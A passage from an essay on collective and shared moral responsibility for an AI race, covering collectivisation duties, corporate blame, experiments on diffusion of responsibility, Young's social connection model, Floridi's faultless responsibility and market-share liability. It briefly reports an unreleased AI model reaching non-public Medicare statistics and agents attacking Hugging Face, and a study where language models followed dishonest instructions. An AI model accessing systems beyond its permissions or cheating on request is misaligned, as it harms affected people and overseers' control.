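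This looks a lot like an AI race, but the story leaves out that the gunmen can speak and that they presumably chose to draw their guns. Any of them could suggest that they all lower their guns on a count of three. Each may have an excuse for not lowering his gun first and still be to blame for never suggesting this.

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins starts from the idea that only an agent can have a duty to act, and only if it is able to. When only a group could save a victim, it seems that nobody has a duty to do so, because a crowd isn't an agent and no single member is able to. She answers that the members can have collectivisation duties, which are duties to take steps towards forming a group that can act. In *Beyond individualism* (2019), she adds that people should signal that they are willing to coordinate when they could do more good together.

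These duties can apply to companies and states as well as people. *Collectives' and individuals' obligations* (Collins and Lawford-Smith, 2016) argues that group agents can have the same kinds of obligations as individuals. Competing developers would begin to meet such a duty by agreeing on a shared aim, such as not letting their models advance faster than their safeguards. Collins would call them a coalition if they shared an aim but had no way of making decisions together. If they also set up a body that could order all of them to pause, they would become what she calls a collective, which could have duties of its own.

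Not everyone accepts these sharp categories. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, thinks group obligations depend first on what people know. Two riders who see a friend fall from her horse ought to help her together, even if they have no group decision procedure. On this view, the developers' duty has grown stronger since 2026 because each now knows that the others are worried too.

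The duty to organise is forward-looking, like the duties in the political theorist Iris Marion Young's account of responsibility for unjust structures, but a company can be to blame for ignoring it. The duty requires a serious attempt, not success. A developer that offers a mutual pause and gets no reply is like the passenger whom everyone ignored, except that the passenger was not also attacking the victim. The developer may have met its duty to organise and still have to answer for the models it goes on to build.

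### How a company's responsibility reaches its members

A company can be to blame without each of its employees being to blame. List compares the members of a group to parts of a person's brain, which contribute to what the person does without being responsible for it. The comparison is misleading in one way, because an employee, unlike a part of the brain, can refuse to take part. But List also says that members can be responsible for the roles they knowingly and voluntarily play. He divides these into enacting roles (such as manager), authorising roles (such as director) and design roles (such as founder).

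Suppose a developer's nine directors vote seven to two to release a model that the company's own tests have shown to be dangerous. None of the seven could have stopped the release alone, since six votes would still have been a majority. But each yes vote is a cause under the NESS test, because any five of the seven were just enough. All seven share the blame if they knew about the tests.

The chief executive carried out the decision, and may have designed the process that put the tests on page 90 of the directors' papers. If he meant the tests to end up there, he may be more to blame than any of the directors, and they may have an excuse.

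A researcher who ran the tests had no vote on the company's decision, but she did have information about the danger. Collins argues that when a state has duties, its citizens have "membership duties" to get it to fulfil them, and employees plausibly have similar ones. If the researcher reported the danger clearly and the company overruled her, she may have done her part, but not if she softened the report to please her manager.

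A contractor who labelled the training data works for a different company. He is responsible for whether he did that work properly, but not for a release he may not have known about in advance.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

A company can also answer for its conduct as a single agent. On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* says OpenAI learnt of this in August but didn't tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address. According to OpenAI, the model saw no personal health records.

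On October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He apologised in the company's name and said that "our response here was not good enough". He didn't claim to have made the mistake himself, and he didn't need to, because as a spokesperson he could admit fault and make promises on OpenAI's behalf.

Kwon gave two explanations for the delay. He said that people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*), and that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

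Either explanation might partly excuse an employee. A security engineer who emailed the other side's security staff may have done what he thought his job required. Neither excuses OpenAI, which had known since July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face and could have decided in advance whom to tell about the next breach, and how soon. OpenAI has since promised to notify those affected even before it understands what happened, and KBC reports that the company told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That is good evidence that it could have acted faster the first time.

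The apology was limited. Kwon called the breach itself accidental, so he mainly admitted to a bad response. Altman, the chief executive, had declined to appear. Kwon also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, so the committee had to rely heavily on the company's own account.

The statement "People were thinking about this as a technical situation" doesn't identify the people involved. If junior staff handled the breach and no rule required them to inform anyone senior, most of the fault may lie with the company and whoever should have written the rule. If an executive knew in August and chose to wait, that executive is to blame too, regardless of what Kwon said on the company's behalf.

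## Experiments on behaviour and blame in shared decisions

Whether someone deserves blame for a shared decision is a moral question, but experiments can test whether people behave worse when they share a decision or hand it to someone else, and whether others then blame them less.

In an early test, Clifford Mynatt and Steven Sherman (1975) had people give advice, either alone or in groups of three, and then told them how it had turned out. Group members felt less responsible than people who had advised alone when the advice turned out badly, but not when it turned out well. A person who gave a third of the advice may be right to feel less responsible for it, but that should be true whether it turned out well or badly.

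### Killing mice for ten euros

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, ten euros each to let mice die. Participants first watched a video of gas killing four mice. Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight. Each member could take ten euros, and if anyone did, all eight of the group's mice were killed. In these groups, 58.6 percent of people took the money.

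A person is pivotal if the outcome depends on their choice. Someone deciding alone is always pivotal, but a group member was pivotal only if the other seven all refused the money. On Falk and colleagues' model, someone who cares only about consequences takes the money when

$$p\,c\le 1$$

where $p$ is the probability that she is pivotal and $c$ is how much she minds the deaths, measured in multiples of what ten euros is worth to her. If $c$ is 5, she refuses when she decides alone, but takes the money in a group if she thinks there is less than a one in five chance that she is pivotal. The researchers asked group members to estimate this chance, and those who gave lower estimates took the money more often. But about 18 percent of those who were certain that they couldn't save the mice refused anyway.

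All the mice in all the groups died, which sounds like a dramatic effect of sharing the decision. Most of it comes from the rule that one choice was enough. If group members had behaved exactly like the people who decided alone, the chance that all eight would refuse would still have been only

$$0.54^8\approx 0.007$$

The three developers in the earlier example are in the same position, because a release by any one of them causes the disaster. Even if sharing the decision didn't make any of them more reckless, the disaster would be more likely than if one of them decided for all three.

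A difference of 13 percentage points between two groups of this size could be luck ($p=0.04$), but Falk and colleagues found a larger one when they replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people who decided alone, 39.7 percent took ten euros instead of letting 15 euros go to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole donation, 58.3 percent of 120 people took the money ($p=0.004$). All the groups and 79 of the people who had decided alone then chose again. The share taking the money rose by another 12.5 points in the groups but hardly changed among people deciding alone.

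In another version, 240 people in groups of eight chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Once someone had destroyed the donation, about 95 percent of those who chose later took the money. The people who chose first behaved much like people who decided alone, with 43.3 percent taking it. In a second round, after most of them had seen their group destroy the donation, 76.7 percent did. Knowing that someone has already destroyed the donation therefore seems to be a more persuasive excuse than thinking someone else might.

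The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, so the experiment saved some of them. The participants learned this only afterwards, so it can't explain their choices.

### Moral wiggle room

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had people choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. About a quarter chose the selfish option. In one variation, two people chose on behalf of a third, who got $1 only if both of them chose selfishly. Each was then much more likely to choose selfishly, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the paper.

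In the Bonn mouse experiment, a group member got her ten euros for certain, so she could be tempted to take the money if she thought her choice would make no difference to the mice. That reasoning doesn't work in the two-person version of the dollar experiment, because she gains the extra dollar and the stranger is harmed only if both people choose selfishly. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has almost the same reasons as if she were deciding alone. The other chooser also gains a dollar, which might sway a few people, but most of the change in behaviour must come from something else, perhaps that nobody can single her out.

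Either person could also have guaranteed the fair split, so both are responsible for an unfair one even on Naumov and Tao's strict definition. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that the stranger can tell from an unfair split that both chose it. They conclude that this variation doesn't involve wiggle room, which depends on hiding the link between a choice and its result. They think diffusion of responsibility is the more likely explanation.

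The better-known variation does hide what the stranger would get. The chooser sees only that one option pays her $6 and the other $5. There is an even chance that the $6 option is also better for the stranger, and she can find out for free by clicking a button. In the original experiment, 44 percent didn't click. When the $6 option was worse for the stranger, 63 percent of choosers took it, including some who had clicked.

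Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, suggests that some may sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know someone will lose. But he thinks people have a duty to find out morally important facts when this is easy. A manager who leaves a safety report unopened on his desk breaks this duty whichever explanation applies to him.

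The original comparison used only 35 people. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders so that remaining ignorant took as much effort as finding out, and arranged the payments so that not even the experimenters could tell who had chosen what. With 54 students, half of them choosers, the selfish share rose from 22 to 78 percent. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me!*, used 213 people and replaced the stranger with a children's hospital. The selfish share rose from 17 to 55 percent.

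Ahumada and colleagues had less success replicating two related experiments, one of which is relevant to races. In that experiment, a 2015 study by Di Tella and colleagues, each "allocator" could take tokens from a partner, who might have accepted a side payment that made both players' tokens less valuable. Some allocators could take eight of the partner's ten tokens and others only two. The partners didn't know which kind of allocator they had, so this could not have affected their behaviour. Yet allocators who could take eight were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the payment. In the replication, the difference was 22.5 points ($p=0.056$). Allocators who could take eight also had a lower opinion of the other partners in the room in the original study, but not in the replication.

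An AI company that profits from racing has a similar interest in believing that its rivals are reckless. But the evidence that such beliefs are self-serving is mixed. Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict what would happen in their charity experiment, and these predictions were about the same as the participants' own.

### Paying someone else to take the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people punish each other. In the main version, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. A "decider" could split 20 points, worth three Swiss francs each, equally among the group, or give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two. He could also hand the decision to the second player, who gained the same amount from the unfair split. One of the remaining two players could then pay a point to take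 away up to seven points from the others.

In a variation with 132 people, the decider could hand the decision to a die instead. The table gives the average number of points the losers took away after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | From the decider | From the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

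The die came up with the unfair split 40 percent of the time, and the second players chose it equally often when they got to decide. Handing the decision to a person was therefore as risky for the losers as handing it to the die, but they took less than half as many points from the player who handed it to a person, most likely because they had someone else to blame.

One complication is that nobody told the losers how often second players were unfair, so they may have expected them to be fairer. Another is that the seven-point limit left losers who took points from the second player with fewer to take from the decider.

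When the losers could not punish anyone, 17 percent of deciders delegated the decision, compared with 56 percent when the losers could. Deciders who delegated earned more on average than those who chose either split themselves. But when losers could punish, delegation did not make unfair splits more common. They occurred in 39 percent of groups when delegation was possible and 38 percent when it wasn't. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), by contrast, found that delegation led to more unfair outcomes.

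Bartling and Fischbacher propose that people assign responsibility according to how much each person's act raised the probability of the bad outcome. If this probability was $p_0$ at the start and $p_1$ after the decider delegated, his share of the responsibility is

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A measure of responsibility based on how much a person's choice raised the probability of an unfair split predicted punishment better than measures based on outcomes or intentions. But that probability was about 39 percent at the start and 40 percent after delegation, so a loser who knew these figures would assign only about 2 percent of the responsibility to the person who delegated, who actually received about a quarter of the punishment. The measure is also a bad guide to what people deserve. It implies that if everyone expects an industry to be careless, a company that hands dangerous work to a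 typically careless contractor is responsible for almost nothing.

Using an intermediary doesn't always help the person in charge. In *Shifting Blame?*, Garofalo and Rott studied what happens when a spokesperson announces an unfair decision. When there was room for shifting blame, recipients punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more often and more heavily than when the decision maker announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to the way the spokespeople delivered the message.

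### Handing the task to a machine

Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. Their *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75 percent when they had to write rules telling a program what to report, and between 12 and 16 percent when they only had to set the program's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

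Someone who sets a program's goal to "profit" doesn't have to tell it to lie. This is much like a boss telling an assistant to get a building permit by Friday and not to bother him with the details. The boss may not have intended a bribe, but he arranged not to know about one, and it would be odd if this excused him.

In other studies in the paper, people gave instructions in ordinary language to human helpers or to language models. The models were far more likely than the humans to follow fully dishonest instructions, though people did not always ask models to cheat more than they asked humans to. Explicit prohibitions on cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

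In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each a human or a machine, shared control of the car. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. If a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

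After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator and not the company, which fits this pattern. But this is only one case, and charging decisions also depend on what prosecutors can prove. Blaming "the car" leaves open how much of that blame belongs to the company that built it or the managers who chose to test it. When a hospital uses a program built on another company's model, there are more parties to blame than participants could choose from in this experiment, and the patient would not know about some of them.

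### From students to executives

Students in these experiments mostly made one anonymous choice with ten euros at stake. Executives in an AI race can talk to each other for months, put objections in writing, and lose their jobs or be sued over what they decide. Some of these differences should make executives behave better than the students, because a colleague can talk them out of a bad idea. Others should make them behave worse, because far more money is at stake and, as in Bonn, people may get used to the thought that others will do it anyway. The experiments don't show which effect is bigger, so the 13 points from the mouse experiment are a poor basis for predicting what a company will do.

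People use the same excuses outside the laboratory. In 2016, the British foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly take Britain's place. Andrew Fastow, who helped hide Enron's losses as its chief financial officer, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". One consulting firm advertised its temporary executives partly by pointing out that they can make unpopular decisions and then leave, so the permanent bosses start with a clean reputation.

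These findings don't show that people in groups deserve less blame. In the mouse experiment, one choice to kill was enough, so everyone who took the money was a cause of the deaths on the NESS test. Each of them could have refused by giving up ten euros. Most of them were right that refusing would not have saved the mice, but whether that makes taking the money acceptable is an ethical question that we can't answer by counting their choices.

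The experiments give us reason to distrust some of our own reactions. If the losers in Zurich punished a decider less simply because there was someone else to punish, the public may blame each of several companies too little after an AI disaster. An executive may sincerely feel that she had little to do with the disaster, though Mynatt and Sherman's groups also felt this way when their advice went wrong, but not when it went well.

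## Duties that do not depend on blame

Forward-looking duties, like the fire brigade's duty to withdraw its carcinogenic uniforms, matter most when everyone who contributed to a harm has an excuse. But if nobody is clearly to blame, it is hard to say who must act and how much each person must do.

### Sweatshops and the social connection model

The best-known answer comes from Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005). It starts from the campaign against sweatshops, where many of the workers are girls of 13 or 14 and a working day can last 16 hours. Campaigners handed out leaflets in front of clothes shops and asked shoppers to take responsibility for these conditions. Many shoppers found this absurd, because it is the factories' owners and managers who mistreat the workers.

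The factory owners have excuses too. In one of Young's examples, the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from an importer, which passed the orders to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, the contractor used many small factories, and the factories gave some of the sewing to home workers. Small subcontractors are often close to bankruptcy, and the firms that hire them press for quick, cheap delivery.

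Young describes a structural injustice as one in which many people and institutions pursue their own goals within accepted rules, and together expose large groups to domination or deprivation while others gain power or wealth. It doesn't require anyone to behave badly. Himmelreich and Lim retell Young's story of Sandy, a single mother whose landlord sells her building, in *AI and Structural Injustice*. The only flat she can afford is 45 minutes from her job, so she spends her savings on a car. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, and she and her children face homelessness. Everyone she dealt with may have treated her decently and obeyed the law.

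Under the liability model, people are responsible for a harm if their acts caused it and they have no excuse. Young contrasts this with a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to work to change it. They can discharge this responsibility only by acting together. The social connection model does not isolate perpetrators, it includes judgment of background conditions that are treated as given under the liability model, and it is more forward-looking than backward-looking.

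The background matters in Sandy's case because the normal conditions are the problem, and nobody departed from them. In a burglary, we can ask who broke the window without asking whether the town is just, because the burglar departed from the town's normal conditions.

The model doesn't replace blame. The shopper's duty doesn't lessen the guilt of a factory manager who beats a worker for joining a union. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, stress that Young meant the two models to complement each other.

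Young also left it unclear what "connection" means. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) finds three possible meanings in her work and problems with each. If people are connected because they depend on an injustice, the model can't explain why Young also gives duties to its victims. If they are connected because they cause it, we have to explain how one shopper causes a sweatshop. The accounts of tiny contributions don't fully solve this problem, since almost anyone who ever bought a shirt counts as a cause under the NESS test. But a weak connection is less troubling here than it would be for blame, because asking a shopper to sign a petition isn't outrageous in the way that calling her guilty of child labour over one shirt would be.

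### Biased algorithms and hidden workers

Writers on AI have mostly used Young's model to analyze bias and working conditions. Lin and Chen, as well as Himmelreich and Lim, discuss a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

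Lin and Chen argue that the liability model has trouble with AI bias because too many people and technologies are involved for anyone to control the result, and even engineers can't fully explain how some systems work. They conclude that nearly everyone in the society that produces the bias shares responsibility for it, from chief executives to ordinary people who let others make the decisions.

The hospital program is a poor example of blamelessness, though. Somebody decided to use cost as a stand-in for illness, and could have checked whether equally ill patients got equal scores. The developers may have been careless, and any company that makes the same choice now that researchers have published the problem has no excuse. The social connection model is more useful for problems that would remain after we dealt with the developers and corrected the program, such as hospitals spending less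 on some patients than on others.

Himmelreich and Lim argue that people can have a duty to correct injustices like this even if nobody is to blame. If I spill water on your laptop entirely by accident, you shouldn't blame me, but I may still have to pay for the repair. They also reject the view that justice is the state's job alone, because technology companies shape people's lives too. They add that people with more power, or who contributed more, have heavier duties, and that some of them may be blameworthy as well.

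Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, finds an even closer parallel to the sweatshops. People in East Africa and South-East Asia label the data that companies use to train AI systems. According to field research she cites, many have very short contracts, long hours and pay at or below subsistence level. Few users know these workers exist, and Buddeberg says companies deliberately hide their work.

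A user who has never heard of data workers can hardly have a duty to campaign for them. Buddeberg answers by combining Young's model with the work of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share responsibility for discovering problems and discussing them publicly, before anyone assigns particular tasks. On this view, not knowing about a problem doesn't free people from responsibility, because finding out is part of that responsibility. This is reasonable for a minister or a journalist, but nobody can investigate everything they buy. For most people, the duty can only be to listen when someone else has done the research.

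Buddeberg also notes that Young gives the victims a share of the duty, since they know the conditions best and have the most reason to change them. This sounds harsh, because a data worker who complains may lose her job. It is fair only if what we ask of people depends on how much risk they can bear, and she may need a union or help from abroad before she can safely act.

### When neglecting a duty becomes a fault

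Young wanted to separate this kind of responsibility from blame, partly because accused people tend to defend themselves instead of helping. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's posthumous book on the subject, objected that the two can't stay separate for long. If I have a duty to do something about an injustice this year and I don't, then next year I am at fault for having done nothing. On Young's view the duty only ever concerns what I do in the future, so I could neglect it my whole life without ever having failed.

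Nussbaum is right about this. If the fire brigade's director finds out about the washing powder and leaves the uniforms in use, and a second cleaner dies, he is to blame for the second death though he was innocent of the first. Young's practical point is a reason to be careful about accusing people, but it doesn't show that they are innocent. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* similarly objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of the American people for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

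A harm that had no culpable actor at first can have one later if it continues. This matters for an AI race because the race goes on for years and people learn about the danger along the way. But someone who neglects a shared duty isn't automatically to blame for everything that follows. For example, a shopper who ignored sweatshops for twenty years has failed to do her own small part.

Young's model is also hard to apply in practice because, as Lin and Chen point out, it sets a goal and leaves people to decide how to pursue it. If a woman gives nothing to charity today, she may give tomorrow, so it's hard to name the day on which she failed. It is much easier if she has promised to give a certain amount by December. People can use an open-ended duty to excuse inaction for a long time, which is a good reason to make duties specific.

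### What a duty on everyone asks of each person

Another objection is that a duty shared by everyone gives no one practical guidance. A nurse who learns that she shares responsibility for biased AI with a billion other people still doesn't know what she should do about it. Each of them may also reason that others are in a better position to act.

Lin and Chen describe two replies. One is Young's own. She gave four grounds on which people can work out their duties:

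- Power, meaning how much someone can influence the process.
- Privilege, meaning how much someone benefits from it.
- Interest, meaning how much someone stands to gain from changing it, as its victims usually do.
- Collective ability, meaning whether someone belongs to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a university.

The other reply is the philosopher Robin Zheng's role-ideal model (2018), on which people should look at the roles they already have, such as teacher, parent, employee or citizen. A hospital manager who buys software can ask whether the supplier tested it on children. A teacher can explain to pupils where training data comes from. Both know more about what their job involves and whom to talk to than about how to reform society in general.

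Lin and Chen give an example from research. American patients from disadvantaged groups report more knee pain than doctors can explain from their X-rays. Earlier practice relied on doctors' judgments, but researchers trained an AI system to predict the pain that patients reported. The system found signs in the X-rays that explained much more of the extra pain. The researchers did their usual job, but they chose their data with the injustice in mind.

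A role can also contribute to harm. A sales director may sincerely think that he does his job best by selling an untested model to hospitals. Zheng's reply depends on some idea of what a good sales director would do, and people disagree about that. It also fails when nobody has the relevant role, as when the developer, the software firm and the hospital each assumed that another had tested the program. Somebody then has to create the role, and those with the most power are best placed to do it.

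### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Young leaves people some freedom to decide what their duties require. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, proposes a stricter rule for cases in which many acts that are morally neutral by themselves produce a bad result together. He argues that ethics usually overlooks such results because it concentrates on intentions, and nobody intended them. His alternative starts from the harm:

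1. Identify the bad outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents whose acts brought it about.
3. Treat every agent in the network as fully responsible by default, whatever it intended.
4. Correct the outcome by changing how the agents behave, for example through laws, codes of conduct or incentives.
5. Repeat this until the outcome is acceptable.

Floridi takes the idea from artificial neural networks, which learn by passing an error back through the network and adjusting its connections. The third step also resembles strict liability, the legal rule that someone can be liable for a harm without being at fault. An agent can escape responsibility by showing it was not involved.

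The last step may be unnecessary if the rule is common knowledge, because agents who all expect to be responsible for a bad result may restrain themselves and each other before it happens.

Floridi illustrates the rule with two Dutch court cases. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that if a third cyclist joins two others, each of the three is fully responsible, not only the one who joined, because any of them can easily put things right. Dutch law also allowed at most three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth tied up beside three others, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

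The cyclists were not faultless, though. Each knew the rule, could see the other two and could have dropped back. The boats also don't fit Floridi's exemption for agents who were not involved. The first three boats were involved, because without them the fourth would have broken no rule. The court excused them because leaving was difficult. In both cases, the decision depended on how easily each party could have prevented the problem.

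### Is it fair, and does it work?

Floridi admits that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for results they never intended. He replies that some cases are tragic, and that the legal philosopher Tony Honoré defended responsibility even for outcomes due to bad luck. In other cases, people know the rule beforehand and can avoid breaking it.

Someone can owe a repair or an apology because of bad luck, as with the spilled water, but bad luck doesn't make them blameworthy. Floridi says his rule is for preventing harm, not for blaming or punishing people, yet he also calls the agents "blameable". The rule is much easier to defend if we drop that word and read "responsible" as "obliged to help put the harm right".

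Knowing the rule beforehand makes it fairer only for people who are free to leave. Floridi accepts that a successful executive can challenge an immoral plan or resign more easily than a young employee can. A cyclist can drop back without losing anything, but a junior engineer with a family and a work visa who resigns may have to leave the country.

The other worry is that if a hundred people share responsibility for a harm, each may feel only a hundredth of it. Floridi avoids this by assigning each person full responsibility, and he expects that the more people are responsible, the more likely it is that some of them will call for caution. But people may still reason that their own caution would make no difference.

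Suppose the mouse experiment in Bonn, where one member who took ten euros doomed the whole group's mice, had a rule that all eight members would lose 20 euros if the mice died. Suppose also that each of the other seven members is 80 percent likely to refuse the money. The chance that all seven refuse is

$$0.8^7\approx 0.21$$

A member who refuses avoids the penalty only if the other seven also refuse, so refusing saves her about $0.21\times 20=4.20$ euros on average. But it costs her the ten euros she could have taken. If she cares only about money, she should take the ten euros and let the mice die.

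The result changes if those who refuse are exempt. She then loses nothing by refusing, whereas taking the money brings her 10 euros and costs her 20. The exemption is therefore essential to the rule. In an AI race, a developer that holds back while its rivals release dangerous models must be able to escape responsibility for those models by showing that it held back. Otherwise it has less reason to do so.

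The rule can also become too broad to be useful. If the chief executive of an AI company and each of its ten million subscribers are all fully responsible for a disaster, calling them responsible doesn't help us decide whom to approach first. Floridi suggests adjusting each agent's responsibility to how well it could have avoided the outcome. That is sensible, but it brings him close to Young's idea that people with more power should do more.

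He also worries that the rule could make people too cautious to do anything new, and suggests incentives for taking limited risks. This objection is serious for a company developing a new medicine, but much weaker when the rule makes people hesitate before releasing a model that might kill a million others.

### Duties in an AI race

Young's four grounds can help show what people should do about an AI race even if none of them is to blame for it. Such a race differs from a sweatshop because its worst outcome might harm everyone, including the people who profited from it. But it resembles her cases in that a few companies and states gain from a process that endangers many people who have no say in it.

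The table applies the four grounds to a frontier developer, a company that supplies its chips or cloud computing, a state and an ordinary user. The duties in the last column are possible applications of Young's model, not duties she proposed.

| | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability | A concrete duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Decides what to train and release | Gains money and influence | Mixed, because it fears a disaster but wants to win | High, because it has few close rivals | Publish the terms of a joint slowdown that it would sign |
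| Chip or cloud supplier | Can put conditions on large orders | Profits whichever developer wins | Low, because a faster race brings more orders | Fairly high, because there are few large suppliers | Let independent inspectors check how much computing power customers use for training |
| State | Can bind every company in its territory | Gains taxes and perhaps military strength | Mixed, because it must protect its citizens but fears its rivals | High, through treaties | Make joint safety limits lawful and enforceable |
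| User | Very little alone | Gets useful tools cheaply | High, because she bears the risk and may lose work | Depends on her employer, union or party | Press one organisation she belongs to to buy AI only on safety conditions |

A frontier developer already has a duty to offer its rivals a mutual limit, and publishing terms makes that duty harder to neglect. A chief executive who says that she would slow down if others did can go on saying so for years. If her company publishes terms that rivals can sign, covering what would stop, for how long and who would check, anyone can see whether the offer is serious. Anthropic's conditional promises are a start, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy that contains them. On Nussbaum's argument, a developer that publishes no such terms by the end of next year would be at fault even if no disaster ever happened.

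A supplier may say that it doesn't decide what people do with its chips, much as J.C. Penney could have said about its orders. *Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* argues that Young's model suits modern business in many ways, because outsourcing and subcontracting link firms too loosely for blame to work well. A supplier can't easily judge whether an AI model is safe, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to approve each one. But it often knows where its largest chip orders went or how much cloud computing a customer used, and inspectors need this information to check whether companies are obeying a joint limit.

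Customers might move to a supplier that asks fewer questions. That is a good reason for suppliers to agree on the same conditions, or to ask a government to impose them, but it hardly justifies doing nothing. The supplier is also the only one of the four with little reason to want the race to slow down. Young's grounds therefore conflict, since the supplier has power and privilege but no interest in change. It would be strange if a lack of interest reduced its duty. Interest helps predict who is likely to act without encouragement, so the supplier will probably need pressure from others.

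A state has the heaviest duty because it can remove the other parties' excuses. If it allows companies to agree on safety limits, they can no longer say competition law prevents them, and if it enforces those limits, they need not fear that a rival will cheat. It can't bind companies abroad, so it also has to negotiate with other states. A government that fears its rivals too much to pause alone can still pass a law that takes effect only when the other governments pass theirs.

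The user's duty is the easiest to exaggerate, since cancelling one subscription will almost certainly change nothing. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* suggests a better approach, arguing that individuals' responsibility for justice requires them to take part in global civil society. Institutions that buy in bulk are a good place to begin. Young mentions that in April 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards. A university with 30,000 students could likewise refuse to buy from an AI developer that won't allow outside inspections, and a lecturer could propose this to its purchasing committee.

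## How law assigns responsibility for harm with many causes

A court can order a company to pay for a harm, but the injured person normally has to prove that the company breached a duty and that the injury probably would not have happened without the breach (the but-for test). When a harm has several possible causes, everyone can escape liability under this rule. If either of two equally careless firms could have caused an injury, the chance that a particular one did is only 50 percent, so the victim can't show that either firm probably caused it and loses against both.

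Courts and legislators have made exceptions to this rule. Some apply when nobody can identify the culprit, while others make companies pay even if nobody was at fault.

### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he hadn't fired that shot. Neither could, so the court held them jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim could collect full damages from either of them. Whoever paid would then have to recover the other's share himself.

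The same court faced a harder case in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her malignant tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken. Only five companies were in the appeal, and possibly none of them had made those pills, so the court would not make them pay all of Sindell's damages.

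Sindell also argued that the companies had acted together because they relied on each other's tests and marketing. The court said this was common practice in industry and didn't amount to a shared plan to skip tests. It also declined to hold the whole industry liable for following a common safety standard. A federal court had suggested such liability in 1972 in a case against six makers of blasting caps, but those six were almost the entire American industry and had left some safety work to their trade association.

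Instead, the court created market-share liability. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills. For example, if DES injured 1,000 women, a company that sold 20 percent of it would pay a fifth of each woman's damages. In total, it would pay about as much as if it had fully compensated the 200 women its own pills probably injured.

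Justice Richardson dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay even though it very probably played no part in causing the plaintiff's injury. He also objected that the majority hadn't defined a "substantial" share of the market. In a later DES case, the Supreme Court of California decided that 10 percent of the national market wasn't a substantial share.

Market-share liability would fit few AI cases, because AI models are not interchangeable like pills made from one formula, and computer records often show which model someone used. It might help if five similar voice-cloning apps all failed to check for consent and no record showed which one a fraudster had used.

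### Asbestos and liability for risk

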